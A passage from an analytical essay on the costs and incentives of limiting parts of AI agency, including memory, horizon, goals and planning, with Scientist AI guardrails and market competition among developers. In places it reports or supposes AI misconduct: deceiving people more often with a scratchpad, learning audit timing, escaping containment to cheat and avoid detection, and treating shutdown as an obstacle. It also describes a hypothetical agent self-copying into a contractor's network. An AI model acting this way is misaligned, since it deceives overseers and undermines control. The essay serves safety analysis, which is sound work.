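This distinction limits what many memory tests can show. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a test in which an agent answers questions about a supplied history shows only that the agent can find and use old information, not that it gained a new ability along the way.

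Research on models that learn by changing their weights is moving quickly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such learning may be closer than most people assume. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model diagnose its own failures and edit its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought people might one day cite this work as a major turning point. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 maths problems it had never seen. The edit weakened an internal pattern associated with running out of tokens before finishing an answer. Correcting a general fault like this is still some way short of learning a particular company's preferences, such as how it wants its invoices handled.

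Two start-ups want to sell something closer to that. Engram plans to train a team's knowledge into a model so that it knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Oak Lab, co-founded by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is building agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

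Others still regard the problem as unsolved. In his September 2026 discussion, Patel asked what technical obstacle would be to blame if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, technology chief at the AI company Zyphra, answered that continual learning might remain unsolved and AI skills might also fail to carry over to new situations, though he thought this unlikely. For the next few years, the lack of continual learning will probably cost customers most in work that depends on unwritten knowledge, and much less where the employer already documents everything.

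### DeChant's conditions for safe memory

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes restricting one type of memory, an agent's record of events it took part in. Such a record could help an agent keep a false story consistent for a long time, or learn when safety audits usually happen. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. Memory could also mislead an honest agent. A household robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might later walk into the neighbour's flat to fetch some, because it had not understood that the owner asked first.

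DeChant does not want to ban such memory, which can also help people monitor agents and explain what they did. He proposes four conditions:

- People can understand what the memories contain.
- Users can add and delete memories.
- Users can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent cannot edit its memories after forming them.

Text files meet the first three requirements with little inconvenience to users, who would probably want those features anyway. The ban on editing, which is meant to stop an agent from improving its record instead of its work, is more inconvenient because an agent also needs to correct outdated notes. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude change and delete files for this reason. A compromise would let the agent add a dated correction without erasing the original entry. Anthropic's managed agents have a weaker safeguard, a log of changes that lets people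 restore earlier versions.

Limits on this type of memory would also be unusually effective, because an agent with internet access can look up most facts its developer left out of its training, but not its own past. Herd is less hopeful about limits on learning in general. An agent might conclude from experience that the word "people" includes AIs, and then apply its instructions about helping people differently. He sees no neat way to block such conclusions while letting the agent learn useful things about its job.

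### Which limits cost users little

Expiry dates cause users little trouble if notes expire only after long disuse. Suppose an assistant has 500 notes that nobody has used for a year, each has a 2% chance of being needed in the next year, and restating one takes a minute. If the assistant deleted them all, the user could expect to spend about ten minutes that year restating the ones they needed. Anthropic already advises developers to consider deleting files that have not been read for a long time. A short deadline would be much worse for some people. If notes expired after 30 days, a bookkeeper's assistant would forget every client's tax arrangements long before the next annual return.

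Companies already sell separate memory for each project or user as a convenience. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project so that business plans don't turn up in a screenplay, as Tom's Guide's *Claude Memory just launched and it syncs with ChatGPT* explains. Google stores Gemini's conversation history separately for each Workspace app, and people who share a document can't see one another's chats about it (Google, 2026). Rakuten's agents keep what they learn within one workspace, and the company still reports 97% fewer errors.

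Teams lose more time when an assistant keeps a separate memory for each employee. If each of 20 employees has to teach an assistant the same 30 facts, at two minutes per fact, the team spends 20 hours on something one person could have done in an hour. A shared store of company facts that agents can read but not change would avoid most of this work without exposing private conversations.

Users lose nothing from a right to delete memories unless they exercise it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains how to review and edit what Claude has saved, or turn memory off. The supplier may lose from such a right, particularly if users can also export their memories, because a rival can more easily win a customer who can bring two years of context with her. Memories stored in files are simple to delete, but deleting information from a model's weights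 is unreliable. DeChant notes that information researchers believed they had removed from a model has sometimes been recoverable.

Customers who use a model with frozen weights currently miss little that they could buy elsewhere, because the leading suppliers all rely mainly on models that don't learn from each customer. Frozen weights also make testing manageable. As *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out, many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. A supplier whose model learned separately from 10,000 customers would have to check 10,000 models, and recheck them as they changed.

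A developer could instead freeze the weights between updates and release a newly trained and tested model every three months. A lesson would then take six weeks on average to get into the model. A lesson that stayed useful for three years would lose about 4% of its value to the delay. One that stayed useful for only two months would lose two thirds, but facts that change so quickly are better kept in a file. But a model that serves everybody can't safely absorb one customer's trade secrets, so frozen weights would most hurt firms whose valuable knowledge is both private and hard to write down.

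## Whether one component can be limited while the others grow

If a supplier keeps a model's weights frozen, a customer can still write down some of its private know-how and send the file with each request. Customers can often get around limits on other components in a similar way, so they lose little from those limits, but the limits are also weak. Other limits may deprive customers of much more than they seem to, because the limited component can't be separated from something buyers want. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), made an influential argument of this kind in 2023.

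### Does a long horizon require goals?

Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. He replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, and that these were more or less the same fact. His argument has four steps:

- Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
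- To finish, an AI must get past each obstacle and then steer back towards the same target. If it drifted to a new target after every surprise, it would never arrive.
- Steering back to a target despite obstacles is what Soares means by wanting something "in the behaviorist sense". He makes no claim about feelings.
- An AI therefore can't become good at long tasks without wanting things in this sense.

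Soares thinks people might start to say that a blender "wants" to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. If he is right, customers who pay for a longer horizon are also paying for goal-directed behaviour, and a developer could not remove that behaviour without losing the longer horizon.

The step about obstacles applies better to some long tasks than others. An agent might convert thousands of files by a fixed method without any surprises. But suppose a 40-hour job brings a surprise every two hours, or 20 in all. To finish half of such jobs, an AI needs a 97% chance of overcoming each one. If a surprise comes only every 20 hours, or twice in all, a 71% chance is enough. One reader of Soares's argument accepted it for plans that the world keeps disrupting but doubted that it applied to design work.

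*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some evidence that coping with obstacles matters. The researchers wrote simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability, and compared agents' scores on them with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. One adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests were above 0.8. These results are preliminary. Better models also tend to be better at most things, so a test unrelated to obstacles might have predicted the scores well too.

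Steering during the task is hard to avoid, because a plan that covered every case would be far too big. If each of the 20 surprises could turn out in three ways, the plan would need about 3.5 billion branches. An AI that reconsiders after each surprise has to deal with only the 20 outcomes that actually occur.

### The target can sit outside the model

Critics of Soares replied that the model that reconsiders the plan doesn't need to hold the goal as its own. After each surprise, the surrounding software can send the model the goal and the current situation and prompt it for the best next step, so the product as a whole steers persistently while the model only answers questions. If somebody changes the goal in the instructions, the model's next answer should serve the new one.

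One critic compared this to an employee who thinks about the next hour and a manager who cares about the next six months. Developers could train a model this way by having people rate each hour of its work on how well it seemed to serve a six-month aim. The result would depend on the raters' judgment.

A defender of Soares answered that the product still wants things by Soares's definition. That is correct, but it makes the conclusion much milder, since a customer can rewrite or delete the instructions. The conclusion is worrying only if the product has a target that people can't see or change.

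Soares separately claims that the target an AI steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. If an AI acquired unintended targets in a similar way and was good at removing obstacles, an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle to remove.

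How far this applies probably depends on training. When developers add a software loop to a model that has mostly learned to predict text, the loop and the instructions supply most of the steering. But developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, and this training may move some of the steering into the weights. Even the critic who pressed the objection hardest expected that models earning high rewards in many settings would start to pursue reward, or something that usually comes with it, though he saw no special connection between this and long tasks.

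Recent incidents support both sides. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Those agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks, and they treated the containment like any other obstacle. He also describes agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified, which is harder to explain by their instructions alone.

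A more direct test would be to change an agent's goal halfway through a long job and count how often it kept working towards the old one. If this almost never happened, developers could lengthen horizons and still keep the goal in text that people can edit. If it happened more often as horizons grew, a cap on goals held inside the model would start to rule out the long tasks customers were paying for.

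### An agent in several parts

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas generalize the separation. They divide agency into four features that one entity usually has but that different systems could supply. They use a person who would like some tea as an example of a single agent, and a company as one example of a divided agent.

| Feature | Person making tea | Company with public shareholders |
|---|---|---|
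| Goal | A cup of tea | Shareholder value, which comes with the legal form of the company |
| Knowledge of the situation | Where the kettle is | Employees and outside firms, such as headhunters |
| Planning | Deciding to go downstairs and boil water | The board of directors |
| Means of acting | Hands and legs | The company's formal powers, such as appointing a chief executive |

The directors may not care about shareholder value for its own sake, and the company can't think, but together they choose a chief executive in pursuit of a goal. People often divide goals, planning and knowledge in other ways too. A coach does the planning for a client who sets the goal and describes the situation. An employee who builds a website to a brief contributes some planning and local knowledge, but may not know why the firm wants the site.

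This suggests that a developer could sell planning without selling anything that has goals of its own. People can already plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in and buys a better lock. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas only describe possible designs, though, and don't claim that divided systems would be easy to build or would sell. They also warn that developers might find it hard to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goals.

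Separating the parts also means passing information between them, which takes money or time. Suppose a planner must read 50,000 tokens about the situation before each of 20 decisions. At $5 per million tokens, software can supply all of this for $5. A person who took five minutes to describe the situation before each decision would need 100 minutes. Customers therefore lose little when a developer keeps the parts separate, as long as software connects them, but connecting all four this way gives the customer an agent again.

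The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described such a product in a 2022 report on the risks of power-seeking AI. Four systems could together automate a chief executive's planning. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide the chosen plan into tasks. The combination would be trying to raise earnings even though no single system in it would be. People could do some of these jobs as a check, but Carlsmith expected pressure to replace them as they became the slowest part of the process.

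### How much planning and awareness do buyers want?

Carlsmith treats the incentives for agentic planning and strategic awareness separately. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards an objective, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means having a model of the world broad enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would achieve. A strategically aware planner could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. Carlsmith thought that self-driving cars lacked it too.

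Buyers want planning because many valuable jobs consist of choosing actions that lead to a result, such as developing and selling a product. They want strategic awareness for work that involves other people's plans, such as business negotiations, politics and war. An AI that ran a company would need both, but a delivery company might need only planning, and a government that wants a briefing on a rival's intentions might need only strategic awareness.

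Buyers may also get a property they never asked for. Carlsmith says manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material, even when customers would pay more for tables that don't burn. Strategic awareness seems to be a similar by-product, because a model trained on huge amounts of internet text will learn about companies, governments and computers, whatever its buyer needs it for. A developer who wanted to withhold strategic awareness would have to give up much of the broad training that makes general models useful. Planning is easier to leave out of a product, because it depends more on what the developer asks the model to do.

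Carlsmith gave most weight to usefulness, but cautiously. He thought people had often been wrong to predict that AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. Writing complex code, for example, once seemed to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether the language models that did it were planning at all.

Buyers may also not want very much goal-directedness, even where it helps. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) describes a range that runs from a thermostat, through a system that also opens and closes the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, calls systems nearer the thermostat end weak pseudo-agents. They make a desired result much more likely but don't search for strange new ways to achieve it or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. For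 example, a household robot might tidy up by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each position.

Grace's economic argument is that stronger pursuit of a slightly wrong goal causes more unwanted side effects. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Suppose a more driven agent completes 90% of jobs instead of 80%, each worth $100, but causes $1,000 of damage in an extra 2% of jobs. On average, the buyer gains $10 per job and loses $20, so the less driven agent is the better purchase. But if three quarters of the damage falls on other people, the buyer counts only $5 of the $20 loss and chooses the more driven agent. Grace likewise expects the market to settle on more agency than would be best for society, but less than the maximum.

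This fits how people use coding agents, since they reject many of the agents' plans and ask for limits on what agents can do. It fits unpredictable work less well. Grace says a rule-following system would not reliably reach its goal in new circumstances, and the 40-hour job with 20 surprises is mostly new circumstances. So weak pseudo-agents should do well in routine work, while buyers with long, unpredictable jobs will accept more side effects.

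Grace also doubts that agents will always be far ahead of people with equally capable tools. Mental arithmetic is faster than fetching a calculator for a trivial sum, but the time spent fetching one hardly matters when someone is choosing a mortgage. Agents should likewise have their biggest advantage in quick, frequent tasks. This argument was more convincing when important projects were slow for other reasons. A research project that takes an agent three hours would take much longer if the agent had to wait for a person 50 times. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* is meant to measure the whole advantage, but when Grace last edited the page in 2024, it had only one sentence, which says that agentic systems often look commercially desirable.

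### What customers can use instead

A cap costs the customer either the value of the component or the cost of the best substitute, whichever is smaller. Substitutes exist for part of every component:

| Cap | Likely substitute | What the customer still loses |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve every action | A script that always answers yes | Very little |
| Only the user may set goals | Asking the AI for a goal and pasting it back as an instruction | A few seconds |
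| Each run must be short | Many short runs linked by notes | Whatever the notes leave out |
| Each model may cover only one field | Several narrow models behind one interface | Work that no narrow model covers, or that falls between fields |
| The product may not store memories | A file that the user adds to a long context | Details that don't fit, and skills nobody can write down |

The memory substitute is cheap for facts but expensive for full records. At 50 tokens each, 500 facts about a user's work come to 25,000 tokens, which the model can read for about 13 cents at $5 per million tokens. The transcripts of 500 conversations might come to 2 million tokens, which would cost $10 each time the model read them and would not fit in a context window of a million tokens.

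For horizon, the quality of the handover notes matters more than the time they take. A 40-hour job split into two-hour runs needs 19 handovers. If each one takes five minutes, they add only 4% to the time. But if each handover has a 1% chance of losing something essential, the whole job has a 17% chance of going wrong for that reason. At 5% per handover, the chance is 62%. A cap on run length therefore limits horizon less as models get better at writing notes.

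Limiting two components at once can prevent a job that an agent could do under either limit alone. Suppose a 40-hour job is worth $1,000. If the agent works in short runs but keeps good notes, the customer loses $50 in handovers. If it does the job in one long run but keeps no notes afterwards, the customer loses $50 in explaining things again on the next job. If it works in short runs and keeps no notes, it can't do the job, and the customer loses the full $1,000. Adding the two separate losses gives only $100, which is far too low because each component can substitute for the other. For components that depend on each other, adding the separate losses gives too high a figure.

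Some limits hold because working around them requires something the customer doesn't control. A user can write a script on her own computer to approve an agent's payments, but the script can't supply the second signature her bank requires.

A cap that customers can easily get around has a low withholding cost partly because it withholds little. It can still be useful if it moves a component somewhere people can inspect it. A goal written in the instructions or a memory stored in a file is easier to check than one the model acquired in training.

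### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose making AI safer by limiting some components of agency but not others. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world, and they think an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the ways that concern them most. Their design, called Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, aims to eliminate goals and restricts the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities. Compared with current agents, it would be very general but would have no execution or planning autonomy and no memory from one question to the next.

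The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. It averages over the plausible theories instead of choosing the best one. Suppose a theory with a 60% chance of being true gives an action a 1% risk of serious harm, and a rival theory with a 40% chance gives it a 30% risk. The average risk is 12.6%. A system with a limit of 5% would block the action, although it would have allowed it if it had used only the more likely theory.

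*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train a predictor without giving it goals. The method labels most of the training text as claims someone made, so the predictor has to explain why people say things instead of learning to say them too. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The researchers call this consequence invariance. A predictor trained this way could forecast that its own answer would start a bank run, but its training would not have favoured answers that cause or prevent one.

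They then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be very rare among all possible predictors, and nothing in the training directly favours them. For example, if 20 errors were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 1 in 10²⁰. But errors can share a cause. If the data never mentioned some hazard, the predictor could miss it in all 20 answers. The proof does not cover mistakes of this kind or deliberate misuse.

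The 2025 paper acknowledges that customers could turn the predictor into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's "master" program. The researchers propose having another copy of the predictor check the questions and answers for danger, and say laws and security will also be necessary. In the 2026 version, any agency the system needs comes from separate code that people can audit. The market would therefore still have agents under this design, but their goals could be much easier to find.

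LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if this is true of the predictor, customers will also compare it with agents that learned by acting, which Gwern would expect to be cleverer. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can design good experiments without reinforcement learning, but in 2025 they noted that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on small, specialised theories. Scientist AI would be an expensive substitute if it needed far more computation to match a model trained by trial and error.

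Customers would give up much less if the predictor were used as a guardrail. An existing agent would do the work, and the predictor would block actions that seemed too dangerous. If an agent took 500 actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocked 1% of them, a person who spent two minutes on each mistake would lose ten minutes. Approving all 500 actions at ten seconds each would take 83 minutes. However, according to the 2025 paper, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so checking every action could add a lot to the computing bill. The guardrail would also have to compete with the checkers that developers already build into their agents, such as the one in Claude Code's automatic mode.

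### What existed by late 2026

No one had demonstrated a complete Scientist AI by then. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026, it announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale (LawZero, 2026).

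An important part of the system in the safety case is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues list what the method for separating claims from facts must do, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the proof's assumptions.

LawZero's published experiments concern existing models. Its *Research* page describes a test on open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence had been affected. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to recognise that it is in training. This work matters for safety, but it is not evidence that a predictor without goals can match an agent.

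According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that attaches to existing commercial models. Someone at the organisation told the outlet that the team would celebrate if other companies' models became nearly as safe and nobody bought the product as a result. Sales of the guardrail would show that firms will pay to have their agents checked, but not that they would accept a predictor instead of an agent.

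## Which limits survive competition

Adding a guardrail to AI agents increases the developer's computing costs and inconveniences customers when it mistakenly blocks harmless actions. Such a limit can cost a developer very little if all its competitors adopt it too, but can be ruinous if it adopts the limit alone, because its customers can leave.

### Two developers and one cap

Suppose two developers sell similar agents to half a million customers each and earn $20 a month per customer. A cap on some component would reduce this to $18, because customers would pay slightly less for the product. If one developer adopted the cap alone, 60% of its customers would move to the other. Agents without the cap sometimes cause accidents that make people distrust the whole industry, so each uncapped product costs both developers an expected $3 million a month. Their monthly profits, in millions of dollars,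 are:

| | B keeps the cap | B drops the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | A 9, B 9 | A 0.6, B 13 |
| A drops the cap | A 13, B 0.6 | A 4, B 4 |

If only A keeps the cap, it earns $3.6 million from its remaining 200,000 customers and loses $3 million of that to accidents with B's agents. Each developer earns more by dropping the cap, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the cap and earn $4 million each, although they could have earned $9 million each by keeping it. Excluding accidents, the cap costs a developer $1 million a month if both adopt it and $6.4 million if only that developer does.

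The result depends on how easily customers switch:

| Customers who leave a developer that caps alone | Profit from keeping the cap alone | Profit from dropping it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.1 million | $8 million |
| 30% | $3.3 million | $10 million |
| 60% | $0.6 million | $13 million |

If only 10% of customers would leave, a developer whose rival keeps the cap earns $9 million by keeping it too and $8 million by dropping it. If the rival drops the cap, keeping it still pays better, by $5.1 million to $4 million, so the cap survives without any agreement. The dilemma appears once a little over a fifth of customers would leave. Tools that carry an assistant's memories to a rival make customers more likely to leave. Anthropic's decision in August to stop asking for approval of each action by default has the same effect, because it makes any product that still asks look slow.

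An informal agreement is harder to keep when there are more competitors. If each of ten rivals independently has a 90% chance of sticking to a cap, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

Customers also have to notice the cap before it can drive them away. If 60% would leave on learning of it but only a quarter of those find out, 15% leave and the cap survives. Users of a coding agent see its approval prompts, but hardly any of them could tell whether the developer had avoided training the agent on outcomes years away. A limit that customers can't see therefore drives away fewer of them, but a rival can also abandon it secretly. Inspectors working inside the companies could help by checking limits that customers don't notice.

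### Forces that reward a limit

Liability can change the payoffs without any agreement between developers. Suppose courts made each developer in the example pay for the harm its own uncapped agents did to outsiders. If that harm exceeded $4 million a month, each developer would do better to keep the cap, whatever its rival did. If victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, the harm would have to exceed $8 million a month.

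Proving who is responsible for what AI agents do may be difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies, and between them they connect his house to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist. The paper proposes a new kind of company that AIs run and identifiable people own. An agent would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend its money, so each contract or payment would be traceable to an owner.

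Careful owners could be at a disadvantage if other agents can't be traced to their owners. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a tax-filing program whose owner nobody can find. The program could avoid tax on its income and undercut programs with known owners. An untraceable agent could also escape paying damages.

Liability is also a weak deterrent to very large harms. A company worth $10 billion that takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage imposes an expected cost of $10 billion, but expects to lose only $100 million itself, since it can't lose more than it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the law should keep existing liability and add regulation.

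Insurance can give firms a reason to limit their agents before anyone is hurt. If an insurer charges $50,000 less a year to cover agents that need approval for large payments, a firm may keep the approval step.

Some buyers will pay for reliability, but only if they can recognise it. Suppose a checked piece of work is worth $100 to a buyer, an unchecked piece is worth $60, and checking costs the seller $25. If half the sellers check and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay any seller about $80. A seller who checks keeps $55 of that and one who doesn't keeps all $80, so sellers stop checking. With a trustworthy audit, checked work sells for $100 and leaves the seller $75, more than the $60 from unchecked work.

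Regulation can turn a lone cap into a common one, provided it covers the whole market. California's freeway order, for example, bound only Waymo.

Accidents can lead a developer to limit itself. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It then resumed some of it under stricter controls.

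Competition for staff can help too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some candidates name whichever practice they think will get them hired.

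### Automation gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why these forces may be too weak. Their model compares two costs for every kind of task. The cost of automating task i is

c_A(i) = i / K

where i runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the task is to automate, and K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to train on. The cost of checking the result is

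c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the wage, t(i) is how long the true outcome takes to appear, and S is the experience of the people who check. A programming error can appear in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail.

A firm automates a task when c_A is below the wage. It can afford to check the result when c_H is below B, the most it is willing to spend on checking. This gives four zones:

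| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Doubling K halves every automation cost, so with enough computing power all tasks end up in the top row. But extra computing power doesn't reduce the cost of human checking, so tasks that were too expensive to check stay in the right-hand column.

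Checking may even become more expensive. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or simulations and lose a fixed share d of that experience each year, so it settles at total yearly practice divided by d. If agents take over four fifths of the routine work juniors used to learn from, and nobody provides simulations instead, experience eventually falls to a fifth of its old level and each check costs five times as much.

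An example with invented numbers shows why a firm would use an agent it can't afford to check. A person does a job reliably for $50. An agent does it for $2, but has a 2% chance of causing $10,000 of harm. A check that would catch the mistake costs $80.

| Choice | Cost if the firm pays for all the harm | Cost if it pays for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the job | $50 | $50 |
| An agent does it and an expert checks | $82 | $82 |
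| An agent does it unchecked | $202 | $22 |

The unchecked agent is the cheapest choice for any firm that expects to pay for less than 24% of the harm. Once a few firms use it and cut their prices towards $22, a firm that still pays a person $50 will struggle to survive, even if its owner would rather be careful.

Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting damage across the economy as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s) × L

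where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can affordably check, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people can check 600 of them, and τ is 0.9. X is then 40. If agents do twice as much work and people can still check only 600 units, X rises to 140. Twice as many agents cause three and a half times the damage.

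### Can human checking keep up?

The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that human checking grows slowly. One reason to doubt it is that the formula makes a decision whose result takes ten years to appear ten times as expensive to check as one whose result takes a year. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker stays responsible throughout the wait. But a checker doesn't always need to wait for the result. A building inspector, for example, can judge wiring by examining it. Catalini and colleagues accept that experience and better monitoring tools can shorten the effective wait.

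Sampling also lets a few people check a lot of work. If an inspector examines 300 randomly chosen jobs and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the jobs are bad, whether the agents did 10,000 jobs or a million. To be equally confident that fewer than one job in 100,000 is disastrous, she would have to examine about 300,000 jobs without finding a disaster. Sampling therefore works well for common, moderate mistakes in similar jobs and badly for rare catastrophes.

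Computers can do some of the checking when the work is a mathematical proof, but most office work has no such test. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results that included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check line by line. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof that a computer has checked can't contain a sign error, so human readers can concentrate on whether the theorem states what they wanted to prove.

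Using one AI to check another is more controversial. Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar systems will share blind spots. If an agent gets 5% of jobs wrong and an AI checker misses a tenth of those mistakes, 0.5% of jobs go out wrong. If shared blind spots make the checker miss 60% of the mistakes, 3% of jobs go out wrong, still fewer than without the checker. But the firm may respond by giving agents three times as much work, and 80% more mistakes would then go out than before it added the checker.

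The equation for experience also leaves out what people learn by checking agents' work. An engineer who spends years finding faults in agents' code surely learns something from it, though perhaps less than she would by writing the code.

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their model from data, so it can't show how fast the gap is growing. Their argument is most convincing for long jobs with slow, hard-to-test results, such as corporate strategy. For software with good tests, checking can keep up much better.

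### Developers as their own customers

Caps on what developers sell would not affect the agents they use for their own research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A developer with faster research can release better models sooner, so it has a reason to build agents even if no customer wants them.

OpenAI's November report gives some idea of this demand. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents finished unaided 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The latter share was 13% in March. Better agents may not explain the whole increase, since researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to give them.

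The median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This comes close to directly measuring the loss from withholding agents, but it covers all the components together, and the choice was hypothetical.

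OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, including time spent on failed attempts. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this running time as research output and reports that in the summer the agents produced over three days of it for every day of human work. By October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

At that scale, research depends heavily on execution autonomy. If agents asked for approval once every five minutes of running time, each researcher would get about 550 requests a day, and answering them would take an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Research also needs working notes that last as long as the project and a long horizon, because an experiment may take days to set up, run and analyse.

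Planning autonomy has mattered less so far. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. In interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and complained about the agents' judgment. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An automated researcher would have to choose its own experiments, so demand for planning autonomy should grow as OpenAI approaches its goal. Generality probably matters least, since most of the work is programming and data analysis.

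A developer that gave up only research agents could fall far behind its rivals. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If AI assistance explained all of it, a developer without research agents would need nearly two years to match a year of its rivals' progress on such tasks. METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence.

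### What holding back has cost

Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

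The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

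The ban on weapons use limits execution autonomy in one kind of work. Anthropic lost its standing with a very large customer over the ban and entered a long legal fight, but the damage was far from ruinous. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Most of its customers had no use for autonomous weapons, so the ban gave them no reason to leave. The court's ruling is more worrying for limits that depend on a supplier's continuing control over its model, because the court treated that control as a reason to distrust the supplier.

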